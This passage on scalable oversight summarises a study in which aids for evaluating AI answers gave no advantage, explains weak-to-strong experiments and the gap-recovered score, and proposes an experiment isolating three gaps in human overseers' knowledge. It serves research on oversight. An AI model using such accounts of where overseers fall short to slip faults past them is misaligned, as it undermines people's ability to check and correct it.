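In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested two simple ways of helping people evaluate an AI system's answers and found no overall advantage for either. After researching the questions online, participants became more confident in the system's answers, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers also reanalysed earlier work in which such methods had seemed to succeed, and concluded that the evaluators' own knowledge, which the AI models of the time lacked, had probably contributed to the success. That advantage shrinks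 as models improve, so results with older models may overstate how much these methods help overseers who know less than the system.

Weak-to-strong experiments, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers, do not measure what the overseer understands. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the weak model stands in for people, and the score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers. For example, if the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong model could reach 90% under ideal training, a strong model that reaches 81% after learning from the weak one scores 0.7. A high score means that the strong model did well despite its teacher's mistakes. The teacher may understand no more than it did before, so the experiment can succeed without closing any of the three gaps.

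An experiment could separate the gaps by giving groups of human overseers the same requests, involving copies of a login system with planted faults, and withholding one thing from each group. One group would not have learned the relevant concept, a second would know the concept but be unable to inspect the code, and a third would know the concept and be able to inspect the code but not hear about the traffic forecast. A control group would have everything. Repeating the experiment with more capable agents and subtler faults would show which group falls behind the control group fastest. Letting each group use the remedy for its gap would show how much of the loss that remedy recovers.
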